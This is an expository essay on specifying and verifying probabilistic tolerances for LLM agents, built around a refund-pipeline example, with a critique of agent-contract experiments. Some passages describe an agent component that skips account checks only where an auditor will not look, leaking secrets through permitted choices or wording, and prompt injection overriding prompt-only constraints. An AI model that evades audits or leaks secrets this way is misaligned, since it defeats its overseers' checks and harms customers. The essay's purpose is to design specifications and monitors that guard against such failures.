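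Probability ranges are awkward to combine. If two agents handle separate requests independently, and each may approve with any probability, then each of the four joint outcomes can have any probability from 0 to 1. But specifying only those ranges would also permit a system in which both agents approve half the time and both refer the other half, which independent agents cannot produce. *Compositional Reasoning for Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2016) notes that the parallel composition of interval Markov chains cannot be constructed explicitly, and shows that a richer model with open choices between actions avoids the problem. *Mixed Nondeterministic-Probabilistic Interfaces* (2020) goes further and lets components share variables. This would help the shop, whose payment call and reply call both use the refund amount. The framework can also combine two specifications into one that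 requires both, so the finance and legal teams could each write their own.

### Guaranteed expected values

Annabelle McIver and Carroll Morgan compare programs by the results they guarantee. Let f be a score that assigns a non-negative number to each final outcome. The *guaranteed expected value* of a program S, written wp(S, f), is the lowest expected score over all ways of resolving its open choices. A program P refines S if, from every starting state,

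wp(S, f) ≤ wp(P, f) for every score f.

For the refund rule, let the score f be 1 for a correct payment or a referral and 0 for a wrong payment. The specification guarantees an expected score of at least 0.999, because the worst behaviour it permits is to approve every request and take the riskier payment transition. The agent that approves 70% of requests and pays a wrong account in 0.04% of those has an expected score of 1 − 0.7 × 0.0004 = 0.99972, which is above this minimum.

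Meeting the guarantee under one score is not enough to show refinement. An agent that approves only 30% of requests but pays a wrong account in 0.2% of those cases, twice the permitted rate, has an expected score of 1 − 0.3 × 0.002 = 0.9994. This still exceeds 0.999 because the referrals dilute the errors. If we lower the score for a referral to 0.999, the specification still guarantees 0.999, but the agent achieves only 0.3 × 0.998 + 0.7 × 0.999 = 0.9987, so it does not refine the specification.

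The written rule was ambiguous about whether the limit of 0.001 applied to each payment or to each request. The automaton applies it to each payment. If the shop meant each request, this agent would be acceptable, and the specification would have to place the limit on the whole run.

When f is 1 for every outcome, an agent that never finishes still scores 0 and fails. McIver and Morgan's definition therefore needs no separate requirement that the agent finish. It also does not cover how a program reaches its result, which suits an end-to-end target. Testing a rule such as "check the account before paying" would require the final outcome to include a log of the actions.

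In *Remarks on Testing Probabilistic Processes*, Deng, van Glabbeek and colleagues develop a related approach that compares processes by running them alongside tests. *May* testing uses the best chance of passing, while *must* testing uses the worst, so it is closer to a guaranteed value. The paper shows that many of the algebraic laws of ordinary testing fail once processes make random choices.

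### Approximate refinement and error credits

An agent that pays a wrong account with probability 0.00100001 fails all three definitions. To allow a small excess, Li, Aguirre and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Refinement of Higher-Order Concurrent Probabilistic Programs (Extended Version)*, use an *approximate coupling*. The distributions μ and ν have one with error ε if, for all scores X and Y between 0 and 1 such that X(a) ≤ Y(b) whenever a R b,

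E_μ[X] ≤ E_ν[Y] + ε.

If X is 1 on a set A and 0 elsewhere, and Y is 1 on the states related to A and 0 elsewhere, this gives μ(A) ≤ ν(R(A)) + ε. This is the ε-bisimulation inequality in one direction only. For an agent that pays a wrong account with probability 0.003, the smallest sufficient ε at the payment step is 0.002.

Li and colleagues also use a lemma that adds the errors of successive steps, weighting each later step's error by how often the run reaches that step. Suppose the decision call wrongly refuses a refund with probability 0.0005, the matching run of the specification approves 70% of requests, and the payment step has an error of 0.002. The total error is then at most 0.0005 + 0.7 × 0.002 = 0.0019.

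The Foxtrot logic tracks error probabilities with *error credits*, which *Error Credits* (2024) introduced to bound the error of a single program. A proof with ε credits can ignore cases whose total probability is at most ε. It can also assign different amounts of credit to the outcomes of a random draw, as long as their probability-weighted average does not exceed the original amount. A proof with 1 credit can establish any statement, since every error probability is at most 1.

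For example, suppose a payment step picks a wrong account with probability 0.001 and the proof has 0.001 credits. The proof can assign one full credit to the wrong account and none to the right one, because the average is 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0 = 0.001. A full credit is enough to dismiss the wrong payment, so only the right payment still needs a proof.

Foxtrot's rejection-sampling example uses credits more cleverly. A *rejection sampler* draws repeatedly until it gets an acceptable value. Suppose it draws a whole number from 0 to 5 with equal probability, returns it if it is at most 3, and otherwise draws again. The result should be indistinguishable from a single draw from 0 to 3, also with equal probability. Proving this requires a refinement in each direction.

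The proof that the sampler refines the direct draw has two cases for each number the sampler draws. If the sampler accepts the number, the proof pairs it with a direct draw of the same number. If the sampler rejects it, the sampler starts again while the direct program takes no step. The sampler has taken a step, so induction covers the rest of the loop.

That induction fails in the other direction. The direct program is now the implementation, and it takes no steps while the sampler rejects numbers. The proof therefore begins with an arbitrarily small positive credit ε. It also uses an accounting device called a *presampling tape* to fix the outcome of the direct draw in advance, so that this outcome can equal the number the sampler eventually accepts. The sampler rejects a number with probability 1/3. The proof assigns 3ε credits to a rejection and none to an acceptance, which keeps the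 average at ε.

Each rejection thus triples the credit. Starting from ε = 0.001, the credit reaches 0.729 after six consecutive rejections and 2.187 after seven, which is more than the one full credit needed to finish the proof. The probability of seven consecutive rejections is 1/2187, or about 0.0005, which is within the initial allowance of 0.001. Since the argument works for every positive ε, the difference between the two programs must be zero.

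Li and colleagues use the same method to verify a function in the cryptography library Sodium that generates uniform random numbers. The proof assistant Rocq has checked all their results. An agent that regenerates a reply until it passes a format check is also a rejection sampler, if each attempt is an independent draw from the same distribution. But the proof for the number sampler uses the exact probability of a rejection, and a proof about a language model would have to assume that probability. The method is therefore better suited to the code around the model than to the model.

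### Refinement inside a larger system

A team that replaces one component wants to avoid verifying the entire pipeline again. *Contextual refinement*, which Foxtrot proves, makes this possible by definition. A program e₁ contextually refines e₂ if, for every surrounding program C that the language's type rules allow, C[e₁]'s highest probability of finishing is at most C[e₂]'s.

Comparing probabilities of finishing also covers other events, because C can be written to finish only when a given event happens. If C runs the payment component and then finishes only when the money has gone to a wrong account, the probability of finishing is the probability of a wrong payment. Contextual refinement therefore prevents the new component from raising the highest possible error rate. As with simulation, a program that never finishes refines everything.

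Comparing traces gives a weaker assurance. Each scheduler of an automaton produces a distribution over traces, and a natural definition of refinement requires every trace distribution of the implementation to also be one of the specification. However, this inclusion can fail when the same component is added to both.

Stoelinga gives an abstract example that also works for refunds. Suppose the shop lets a payment component save time by skipping the account check on either card refunds or vouchers, but not both. After the component receives a batch, an auditor flips a coin and announces which kind they will inspect. Before the announcement, the specified component decides which check to skip. The implementation waits for the announcement and then skips the check on the other kind.

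Without the auditor's coin, a scheduler can choose the announcement. The specified component can then produce every trace distribution of the implementation, because its scheduler can coordinate the component's decision with the announcement that follows. When an auditor flips the coin instead, the specified component skips the inspected check half the time, but the implementation never skips it, so the auditor never catches it. Simulation rules out this implementation from the start. After receiving the batch, the implementation can still respond to either announcement, but the specified component has already made its decision, so no single state of the specification can match both responses.

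Simulation is preserved under composition because the other component's random draw multiplies the weights in the coupling. If w(x, y) is the weight coupling implementation state x with specification state y, and the other component moves to state z with probability κ(z), then w(x, y)κ(z) is the weight coupling (x, z) with (y, z). *Assume-Guarantee Abstraction Refinement for Probabilistic Systems* (2012) proves the general result, and also that simulations can be chained from one version to the next.

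In *Observing Branching Structure Through Probabilistic Contexts*, Lynch, Segala and Vaandrager (2007) proved that, for probabilistic automata, any relation that guarantees inclusion of trace distributions and is preserved under parallel composition must be at least as strict as simulation. Their proof uses a component that announces the implementation's state and a scheduler that ensures the announcements are correct.

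This result depends on a scheduler that can see all earlier random outcomes in every component. In an example from Li and colleagues, a program flips a coin, then makes an open choice between numbers, and finishes if the two agree. A scheduler that sees the coin can make it finish with probability 1. If the program makes the open choice before flipping the coin, no scheduler can do better than one half. This is why Foxtrot doesn't allow a proof to fix the specification's random draws in advance. If it did, the scheduler could base its choices on draws that had not happened yet, and one could then prove in the logic that 1 is at most one half.

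For agents, a scheduler that sees everything is often a reasonable worst case. The payment call reads the decision call's output, so its behaviour can depend on an earlier random draw. When a component has no access to a draw, the worst case may overstate the risk, but the upper limit it gives on the error rate is still valid.

The proof of composition assumes that components interact only through the actions in the model, which is easy to get wrong with language models. If the observation map gives every confirmation message the same label, two reply components may look equivalent, but a later call that reads the full message may respond differently to two wordings of the same confirmation. The labels must therefore record every difference that a later component can react to, even those the shop would consider harmless.

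### Refinement and secrecy

Refinement is attractive because it leaves an agent free to choose among permitted behaviours, but those choices can reveal secrets. Suppose the policy allows a refund, so the agent may either approve it or refer it. The customer's file records whether the shop once investigated them for fraud, which an outsider must not learn. An agent that refers investigated customers and approves everyone else follows the refund rule in every run, but anyone who knows how it decides can tell from the decision whether the customer was investigated.

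This is a serious objection to using refinement as the only standard of correctness. The specification permits the same two decisions for both groups of customers, so the permitted decisions don't reveal the secret. The implementation removes a different option for each group. Each removal is a legitimate refinement, but together they reveal the secret. An agent that approved customers of one nationality and referred those of another would also pass, because the specification permits both decisions for every customer.

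No single trace shows the problem, since "referred" is a permitted result for everyone. Secrecy is a property of a set of traces and requires a comparison between runs with different secrets. For a public request x and any two possible secrets h and h′, the specification could require

d(μ_{x,h}, μ_{x,h′}) ≤ δ,

where d is the total variation distance and each μ is the distribution of what an outsider can see. With δ = 0.1, an outsider who considers the two secrets equally likely and sees one run can guess the right one at most 55% of the time. The agent that refers only investigated customers has a distance of 1, so it gives the secret away completely. This requirement needs its own observation map, because an agent could hide the same information in its choice of wording, which the map for the refund rule ignores.

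Refinement can still limit wrong payments despite this objection, but the shop must state secrecy as a separate requirement and check it again whenever it replaces a component. Alternatively, the specification can leave no choice that could depend on the secret. Li and colleagues prove that a *one-time pad*, which encrypts a message by adding a random key to it, is contextually equivalent to a single random draw. The encrypted text reveals nothing about the message because the draw doesn't involve it. The shop could likewise have ordinary software choose the wording of each reply from a fixed distribution. But the shop would then have to specify frequencies it doesn't care about, whereas the separate requirement allows any frequencies that are nearly the same for all secrets.

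Assuming that the scheduler sees everything is too pessimistic for many secrecy proofs. Such a scheduler can read a secret and reveal it through the order of two harmless messages, even if no real component could do so. *Making Random Choices Invisible to the Scheduler* (Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2010) addresses this by hiding random outcomes from the scheduler. Li and colleagues leave such restrictions to future work, with cryptographic protocols in mind. In the refund pipeline, a queue that sends messages in order of arrival has no access to customers' files and can safely be treated as a restricted scheduler. The language model makes most of the open choices, and if the customer's file is in its context, a secrecy proof has to assume that any of those choices may depend on the file.

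## Tolerances that an agent specification can state

The refund rule's limit of 0.001 on wrong payments is a *tolerance*, the amount of deviation or failure that a specification permits. A tolerance can take at least five forms, and each leaves out something the shop probably cares about.

### Caps on a bad event and on distance

The simplest tolerance caps the probability that a bad event happens at any point in a run:

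P[F bad] ≤ ε

The shop's end-to-end target has this form. Dantas and colleagues recommend such caps for agents, such as a probability below 0.01 that an agent reads data without authenticating first. The practice is still rare, and only one of the 38 studies in their survey deals with probabilistic safety.

A cap of this kind counts runs, so a run with three wrong payments counts the same as a run with one. A €5 mistake also counts the same as a €5,000 mistake, and the cap doesn't reflect which customers the failures affect.

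Another form limits the distance from a reference system:

d(μ_x, ν_x) ≤ ε for every request x

Here μ_x is the agent's distribution over traces for request x, ν_x is the reference's, and d is the total variation distance. This tolerance suits a team moving a pinned model to new hardware. Its main advantage is covering every observable event, including failures that nobody thought to name.

This tolerance limits rare events poorly, though. Suppose the reference pays a stranger in one run in a million. With ε = 0.006, the new system could pay strangers in 0.6% of runs, about 6,000 times as often, and still be within the tolerance. The tolerance also counts improvements as deviations. If the reference mishandles a certain request 2% of the time and the new system never does, the distance is at least 0.02, so the better system fails.

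### Temporary deviations and (p, δ, k)-satisfaction

A specification can also permit a deviation on condition that the agent recovers by a deadline:

P[ G (deviation ⇒ F≤k normal) ] ≥ p

F≤k means "within k steps". For example, the refund pipeline might tell a customer that the money is on its way before the payment has gone through. If the payment then fails, the shop could allow the pipeline two steps to send a correction. It would not want to give the same allowance for a payment to the wrong person, because a stranger may never return the money.

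*Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) builds a full definition around this idea. A contract consists of preconditions that must hold before the agent begins, invariants on the agent's state, governance constraints on its actions, and a recovery map. Each invariant or governance constraint is either *hard* or *soft*. A single violation of a hard constraint breaches the contract, while a soft constraint may fail for a short time. The recovery map assigns corrective actions to violated soft constraints. For the refund pipeline, "never pay more than the order price" would be a hard constraint and "keep a professional tone" would be a soft one.

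Let C_hard(t) be the fraction of hard constraints that hold at step t, and C_soft(t) the fraction of soft constraints that do. An agent *(p, δ, k)-satisfies* its contract over a session of length T if it meets two conditions, given that the preconditions hold at the start. The hard condition is

P[ C_hard(t) = 1 for every t from 0 to T ] ≥ p

and the soft condition is

P[ for every t from 0 to T with C_soft(t) < 1 − δ, there is a t′ from t to min(t + k, T) with C_soft(t′) ≥ 1 − δ ] ≥ p.

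Suppose a contract has ten soft constraints, p = 0.99, δ = 0.1 and k = 3. One soft constraint may fail at any step. If two fail at step 5, the number failing must fall to one or zero by step 8. At least 99% of sessions must meet this requirement throughout, and at least 99% must have no hard violations.

Bhardwaj also writes the two conditions as temporal formulas:

P≥p [ G (C_hard = 1) ]

P≥p [ G (C_soft < 1 − δ ⇒ F≤k (C_soft ≥ 1 − δ)) ]

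He presents both formulas as PCTL, but the soft one strictly belongs to PCTL*, because F≤k appears inside G without a P operator of its own. Both need the limit T, since G by itself covers a run of any length. In the definition, the time for recovery ends with the session, so a session whose last step falls below 1 − δ fails the soft condition, however large k is.

The definition is more permissive than it may look. When p = 0.99, a "hard" constraint can fail in one session in a hundred. The two conditions apply separately, so as few as 98% of sessions might meet both. The soft condition limits how long a deviation lasts but not how often it returns. With k = 3, an agent could repeatedly deviate for three steps and recover for one, spending about three quarters of the session outside the tolerance. Because C_soft is a fraction, one soft constraint out of ten could also fail at every step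 without needing recovery, so the refund pipeline could be rude in every message.

The session length T matters as much as the other numbers. Suppose an agent breaks a hard constraint with probability 0.001 at each step, independently of the other steps. The probability of a session with no hard violations is 0.990 for ten steps and 0.905 for a hundred, so the agent meets p = 0.99 only at the shorter length.

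### What the experiments measured

Bhardwaj ran 1,980 live sessions in which seven language models from six companies acted as financial advisers on ten tasks. Only the main experiment included all seven models.

| Experiment | Models | Sessions | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| With and without a contract | 7 | 420 | six turns per session |
| Longer sessions | 4 | 240 | twelve turns per session |
| Adversarial prompts | 4 | 720 | one of three kinds of attack at turn 3 |
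| Reduced contracts | 4 | 600 | the full contract and four reduced versions |

In the main experiment, each model ran every task three times with a contract and three times without. The agents with a contract had its rules in their prompt, and a monitor could prompt them once per turn to correct a soft violation. The other agents had only the background to the task. GPT-4o-mini, one of the seven models tested, judged every reply against 12 constraints. Bhardwaj describes a plan to compare this judge with a human expert on 100 sessions, but he doesn't report how often they agreed.

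On average, the agents met 97.3% of hard constraints with a contract and 96.1% without. The improvement was statistically significant for two models, Mistral Large 3 (from 83.8% to 88.2%) and Claude Opus 4.6 (from 91.4% to 94.6%). Surprisingly, average soft compliance was lower with a contract (82.9%) than without (98.2%). Agents with a contract averaged between 5.2 and 6.8 soft violations per session, depending on the model, compared with between 0 and 0.3 for agents without one.

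Bhardwaj's explanation is that the contract reveals violations that "uncontracted baselines miss entirely". But he also writes that the same evaluator checked the uncontracted sessions afterwards. If it applied the same soft constraints, it should have found violations there too, and the results would suggest that the contract made soft behaviour worse. The sequel, *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), instead states that the baseline detects roughly zero soft violations "by construction", because an agent without a monitor has no way to report them. In that case the comparison shows only that one group had a monitor, and under either explanation it does not show that contracts reduce soft violations.

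The headline figure of 88% to 100% hard compliance is the average share of constraints met, whereas the hard condition concerns the probability that a whole session has no hard violations. Mistral Large 3 met 88.2% of its hard constraints but had 4.23 hard violations per session. If these were spread evenly, every session had at least one. GPT-5.2 had no hard violations in its 30 sessions with a contract. This is a good result, but an agent that commits hard violations in 2% of sessions would also have none in 30 sessions more than half the time.

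The longer sessions confirm that T belongs in the contract. When the number of turns doubled from six to twelve, GPT-5.2's soft violations rose from 6.07 to 15.70 per session, so the rate per turn also rose. Scores also depend on what the contract includes. In the experiment with reduced contracts, removing the soft constraints raised GPT-5.2's overall reliability score from 0.949 to 0.975 because there were fewer rules to break.

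Bhardwaj's 200 benchmark scenarios are separate from these sessions. Each is a prewritten trace of five to eight steps with the violations already labelled, and no language model took part. The monitor found every labelled violation, which is evidence that the software applies its rules as written, but not that the system can recognize a violation in a real reply, since a scenario might already contain, for instance, a field recording that the output includes personal data. The sequel describes the 1,980 sessions as covering these 200 scenarios, which the original paper contradicts.

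### One symbol with three meanings

Other work uses the same three symbols differently. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cites Bhardwaj's definition but describes 1 − δ as a confidence level and k as the length of a window of steps. In Bhardwaj's own AgentAssay, the share of k consecutive observations that satisfy the contract must exceed p, and δ limits a "drift" score for how far the agent has moved from its expected behaviour.

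Suppose a supplier promises that its agent satisfies a contract with (p, δ, k) = (0.99, 0.05, 3). Under the original definition, up to 5% of soft constraints may fail at a step, and the agent has three steps to recover from anything worse. As Bensalem and colleagues describe it, the supplier is 95% confident in a claim about windows of three steps. AgentAssay's version requires all three observations to pass, because two out of three is less than 99%. An agent that fails 10% of the time would pass all three about 73% of the time, though it would also have to keep its drift below 0.05.

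If the shop asks the supplier to lower δ from 0.05 to 0.01, the supplier must provide a better agent under the original definition, but only more evidence about the existing agent under the confidence reading. A specification should therefore define each symbol in words, including what it counts.

### Expected loss and severity

A cap on expected loss takes the size of each mistake into account:

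E[ℓ(τ)] ≤ c

Here ℓ(τ) is the loss in euros that trace τ causes. Suppose the refund pipeline sends €40 to a wrong account in 0.4% of runs and gets the amount wrong by €10 in another 0.5%. The expected loss is 0.004 × 40 + 0.005 × 10 = €0.21 per run, which is within a cap of €0.30.

The cap also limits the probability of large losses. If losses cannot be negative, Markov's inequality gives P[ℓ ≥ a] ≤ c/a. With c = €0.30, a loss of €300 or more occurs in at most 0.1% of runs. The cap still allows rare disasters, since a loss of €300,000 in one run in a million adds only €0.30 to the average.

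The shop must also decide whose losses count. If it counts only its own money, wrongly refusing a refund looks like a gain, so the measure should include what customers lose. Some harms are hard to price, such as disclosing a customer's address to their former partner.

Separate caps for each class of severity avoid putting everything in euros:

P[F failure of class i] ≤ ε_i for each class i

Rabanser and colleagues treat severity as a separate dimension of reliability and cite aviation, where the US regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. A single target covering both crashes and delayed flights would be useless. For the refund pipeline, the shop might allow payments to the wrong account in 0.1% of runs, wrong amounts or unsupported decisions in 0.5%, and replies that contradict the record in 0.4%. These caps add up to 1%, so a pipeline that meets all of them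 also meets the overall target, however the failures overlap. With only the overall cap, all of the permitted failures could be payments to the wrong account.

Someone still has to define the classes, and a class can contain very different harms. A €5 payment and a €5,000 payment to a wrong account would fall under the same cap. Small caps also take many more test runs to check than large ones.

### Averages and chosen inputs

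All of these tolerances change their meaning depending on whether they apply on average or to every input. Let f(x) be the probability that the agent fails on request x, and D(x) the share of requests that are x. An average guarantee requires

Σ D(x) f(x) ≤ ε

while a per-input guarantee requires f(x) ≤ ε for every x. The per-input guarantee implies the average one, but not the other way round.

An average failure rate of 0.1% could mean that every request has a one in a thousand chance of failing, or that 0.1% of requests always fail and the rest never do. Either way, an agent that runs a million times a day fails about 1,000 times a day. The difference matters when someone is looking for failures, because in the second case an attacker can find a request that always fails in the attacker's favour and keep sending it. If such attacks grow to 1% of traffic, the overall failure rate rises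 to 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 1.1%, even though the agent has not changed.

Testing with adversarial prompts helps to find such requests, but the result is another average, taken over a prepared set of prompts. In Bhardwaj's experiment, Llama 3.3 70B's hard compliance fell from 100% to 93.3% when the prompt contained conflicting advice, and stayed at 100% under the other two kinds of attack. A real attacker can keep changing the wording until something works, and no number of samples can cover every message a customer could write.

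Ordinary software can guarantee against the worst failures on every input, which testing cannot do. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) classifies constraints by how strongly a program enforces them. A constraint that appears only in the prompt fails whenever the model errs or injected text overrides it. A constraint checked by code fails only when the check has a bug. The strongest kind removes the capability, for example by never giving the model access to a tool.

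The refund pipeline could use this approach for payments. The payment software would accept an order number from the model and look up the account itself, so no message could make the model supply a stranger's account number. The model could still name the wrong order, so the shop would also keep a cap on wrong payments.

Caps for named groups of customers fall between an average and a per-input guarantee:

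P[failure | request belongs to group g] ≤ ε_g

In the earlier example, a cap of 2% for customers who had changed banks would have caught the failures that the overall 1% target missed, but such caps protect only groups that someone has thought to list.

### The conditions behind a number

Bhardwaj and colleagues attach a scope to every reliability certificate. It specifies the distribution of tasks, the model versions and the way the agents are connected, and the certificate applies only within that scope. Their measurements show why this is necessary. They ran two agents in sequence on retail and financial tasks and scored the results with ordinary code. When both agents used the same Mistral model, the second failed in 37% of runs. When the first agent used the stronger Grok 4.5, the unchanged second agent failed in only 6%, because it received better input. When they instead switched the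 second agent to a smaller Mistral model, its failure rate rose to 51%.

Settings can matter even more. Bhardwaj and colleagues used a temperature of 0.2 and a limit of 160 output tokens for all runs. Under these settings, a reasoning model from Meta returned 1,352 empty replies in 2,000 planned runs. They left the empty replies out of the scoring and warn that the remaining runs are a selected group. The model failed once in 635 scored runs (0.16%), but counting the empty replies as failures would raise the rate to about 68%. For a customer waiting for a refund, an empty reply is a failure, so a specification has to state how to count runs that produce no result.

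The conditions should also cover the provider's software. In the original contract experiments, Bhardwaj found that Microsoft Azure's default content filter blocked 40% to 60% of legitimate sessions because terms in the contract's rules, such as "prohibited", triggered it. He switched to a less restrictive filter for the main experiments, so his results do not apply to an agent behind the default filter.

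Bensalem and colleagues borrow the term *operational design domain* from automated vehicle engineering to describe the circumstances in which a system's guarantees hold. Outside that domain, their proposed architecture restricts the agent's plan or hands control to a person. The refund pipeline's domain might exclude messages in languages that the tests did not cover, or periods when the order database is unavailable.

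Let A mean that a request is within the domain. The shop should require P[success | A] ≥ p, as Bhardwaj's definition does with its preconditions, rather than P[A ⇒ success] ≥ p, which counts every request outside the domain as a success. If only 1% of requests were within the domain, an agent could fail on every request inside it and still satisfy the second requirement with p = 0.99. Under the conditional requirement, a supplier could still make the domain so narrow that the guarantee rarely applies, so the shop should also track how often requests fall outside the domain.

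Any guarantee also needs an expiry date. Bhardwaj and colleagues write that a model upgrade invalidates a certificate, which seems right even when the new model is probably better. They do not know how fast a certificate becomes less reliable as conditions gradually change. Even with a pinned model, customers can start asking for different things and attackers can learn what works, so the choice of date is partly guesswork.

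### A tolerance statement for the refund pipeline

*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) divides an agent's contract into its context and preconditions, its input domain, the acceptable outcomes, a procedure for reaching a verdict, and an operating envelope of limits and absolute prohibitions. A tolerance statement for the refund pipeline needs all of these. The example below uses illustrative numbers.

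| Clause | Reason |
|---|---|
| **Requests.** This statement covers refund requests in English from the web form, in the same mix as the last three months. All other requests go to staff. | The failure rate depends on which requests arrive. |
| **Configuration.** The release record lists the model version, prompts, sampling settings, tools and content filter. | A change to any of these creates a different agent. |
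| **Run length.** A run starts with the customer's message and lasts at most 30 steps. A run that reaches the limit without a final reply counts as an unsupported decision. | More steps give more chances to fail, and customers need an answer. |
| **Failure caps.** At most 0.1% of runs pay a wrong account, 0.5% have a wrong amount or unsupported decision, and 0.4% end with a reply that contradicts the record. | The total stays within 1%, and the worst failures cannot use up the whole allowance. |
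| **Groups.** At most 2% of runs go wrong among customers with new bank details, and at most 2% among refunds above €200. | A good average can hide a group that the pipeline serves badly. |
| **Recovery.** A contradictory reply does not count if the pipeline corrects it within two steps. Wrong payments always count. | A quick correction repairs a misleading message, but the money may be gone. |
| **Loss.** The expected loss to the shop and its customers is at most €0.30 per run. | The failure caps ignore the amounts involved. |
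| **Code limits.** The payment software takes the account from the order record, never pays more than the order price, and sends refunds above €500 to a person. | Attackers can choose their inputs, and an average loss leaves room for rare disasters. |
| **Verdict.** Payment records and the written policy decide whether a run went wrong. A run without a verdict counts as a failure in every class. | The agent's own account may be false, and leaving out empty runs can hide most failures. |
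| **Evidence.** For each cap, the acceptance test has a confidence level of at least 95%. | A tolerance is of little use if a bad pipeline can easily pass the test. |
| **Expiry.** The statement lapses after 90 days, or earlier if the configuration or refund policy changes. | Customers and attackers change even when the software does not. |

The statement sets no limit on distance from a reference system because the shop has no pipeline whose behaviour it wants to copy. The shop would need one if it added the secrecy requirement for customers it had once investigated for fraud.

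Code can check some of these clauses on every run. The system in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) translates rules about tool calls into finite automata, which always give the same result for the same trace. It could check, for example, that the pipeline looked up the order before paying. It is harder to write such a rule for whether the policy supports a decision, so the shop will probably need a person or another model to judge that, and that judge will make mistakes too.

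## How small differences between systems grow over a run

The refund pipeline's tolerances apply to whole runs of up to 30 steps, whereas ε-bisimulation limits the difference between two systems at each step. To relate the two, we need to know how the differences accumulate. In the worst case, the probability of a visible difference grows almost in proportion to the number of steps. Small shifts in common choices accumulate more slowly, but the total loss from mistakes can grow much faster.

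### Running two systems side by side

*Coupling* two random systems means running them together with linked random draws, so that each still behaves exactly as it would alone. As with the refund decision, we can draw the next states of two ε-bisimilar states jointly, so that they are related with probability at least 1 − ε. Spork and colleagues first draw the first system's next state s′ as usual, then draw the second system's next state from a distribution that depends on s′. Averaged over s′, these distributions equal the second system's own next-state probabilities.

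The proof of the central bound repeats this draw at every step. If the two new states are related, they carry the same label and are again ε-bisimilar, so we can make another joint draw from them. If they are unrelated, the match has broken and the two systems continue independently. The match survives k steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^k, and in those runs the two traces are identical. The systems can therefore disagree about an event only in the remaining runs, so the total variation distance between their k-step traces satisfies

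d ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^k ≤ kε.

The second inequality holds because the match can break at any of k steps, each time with probability at most ε. Bian and Abate (2017) proved the bound by induction instead. If the distance after k − 1 steps is at most δ, one more step raises it to at most ε + δ − εδ, which equals 1 − (1 − ε)(1 − δ).

The table also converts each distance for ε = 0.01 into the best observer's chance of naming the right system, ½ + ½d.

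| Steps | Largest distance, ε = 0.001 | Largest distance, ε = 0.01 | Observer's best chance, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.005 | 0.049 | 52.5% |
| 30 | 0.030 | 0.260 | 63.0% |
| 100 | 0.095 | 0.634 | 81.7% |
| 500 | 0.394 | 0.993 | 99.7% |

So two systems that look nearly identical at each step can be easy to distinguish after a hundred steps. The shop can also use the bound to calculate how small ε must be. If the reference pipeline fails in 0.4% of runs, the 1% target allows a distance of 0.006 over the whole run, so a 30-step run requires an ε of at most about 0.0002.

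The result depends on what counts as a step, so an ε is close to meaningless unless the step is defined. If each token is a step, a run may have 10,000 steps, and the same ε of 0.0002 allows a distance of 0.86.

Bian and Abate show that no smaller bound can hold in general. In their example, one system never reaches a state labelled a, while the other reaches it with probability ε at each step. For the refund pipeline, a could be a payment to a wrong account. The second system makes such a payment within k steps with probability exactly 1 − (1 − ε)^k. The best observer waits for a wrong payment and names the faulty system if one occurs, or the perfect system otherwise.

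However, the bound can be far too pessimistic for particular pairs of systems. Bian and Abate test it on a weather model with continuous humidity, which they approximate using 1,000 humidity levels. With ε = 0.001, the bound allows an error of 0.003 in the probability of two consecutive rainy days within the next three days, but the actual error is about 0.0004. The gap is wider in another of their examples, where two systems make the same random choice one step apart. The smallest ε that relates them is 0.5, so the bound after two steps is 0.75, but their traces have the same distribution.

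### Runs without a fixed length

The k-step bound approaches 1 as k grows, so it is of little use for runs that have no fixed limit. Spork and colleagues describe a bound that uses the average length of a run instead. Let g label the event of interest, such as a wrong payment, and let N be the number of steps that the first system takes before it reaches g or a state from which g is impossible. Then

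|P_s[F g] − P_t[F g]| ≤ ε · E[N].

This bound also follows from coupling. The coupled runs can first differ at step i only if the outcome is still undecided by then, so this happens with probability at most ε · P[N ≥ i]. Summing these bounds over all steps gives ε · E[N].

Suppose an agent can approve a request, refuse it or ask the customer another question. At each step, the reference approves with probability 0.10, refuses with probability 0.10 and asks a question with probability 0.80. Its replacement asks questions equally often but approves with probability 0.09 and refuses with probability 0.11. Both take five steps on average to reach a decision. The reference eventually approves 50% of requests and the replacement 45%. This difference of 0.05 equals ε, which is 0.01 here, times the expected number of steps. Spork and colleagues use an example of the same form to show that the bound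 cannot be improved in general.

The bound is most useful when a few long runs would otherwise determine the result. If the refund pipeline takes six steps on average but may take up to 30, then at ε = 0.01 the expected-length bound is 0.06, while the 30-step bound is 0.26. The expected-length bound covers only the probability of reaching g, not every event in the trace. Spork and colleagues credit a more general version to Haesaert and colleagues, who worked in control theory. That version covers any property that a finite automaton can recognize from a finite run, such as whether the pipeline ever pays before looking up the order.

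The formula requires that the states from which g is impossible, and only those, carry a label of their own. Suppose g is a completed payment and two agents are waiting for a bank to confirm one. The confirmation will never come for the first agent, but it comes for the second with probability ε at each check. If both waiting states carry the label "waiting", they are ε-bisimilar however small ε is. Yet the first agent's probability of eventually completing the payment is 0 and the second's is 1. The formula would allow no difference between these probabilities, because N is 0 for the first agent.

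The proof breaks down here because the two states still match when the first agent's outcome is already settled and the second's is not. Labelling the first state "stuck" makes the two states unrelated and removes the problem. Spork and colleagues call the extra label natural, since verification tools usually identify such states before they compute anything else. Identifying them is easy when the whole chain is written out, but much harder for a language-model agent, where nobody may know whether a run that keeps retrying is stuck. A step limit is safer for an agent specification because the k-step bound doesn't need this label.

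### Replacing components one at a time

Cryptographers add up small differences in a similar way. To prove that a real system is nearly as secure as an ideal one, they define a series of intermediate systems, or *hybrids*, and show that neighbouring hybrids are hard to tell apart. For the refund pipeline, let H₀ consist of five ideal calls, and let Hᵢ use the real version of the first i calls and the ideal version of the rest. H₅ is then the real pipeline, and

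|P[H₀ fails] − P[H₅ fails]| ≤ Σ |P[Hᵢ₋₁ fails] − P[Hᵢ fails]|,

where the sum runs from i = 1 to 5. If each replacement changes the failure probability by at most 0.002, all five together change it by at most 0.01.

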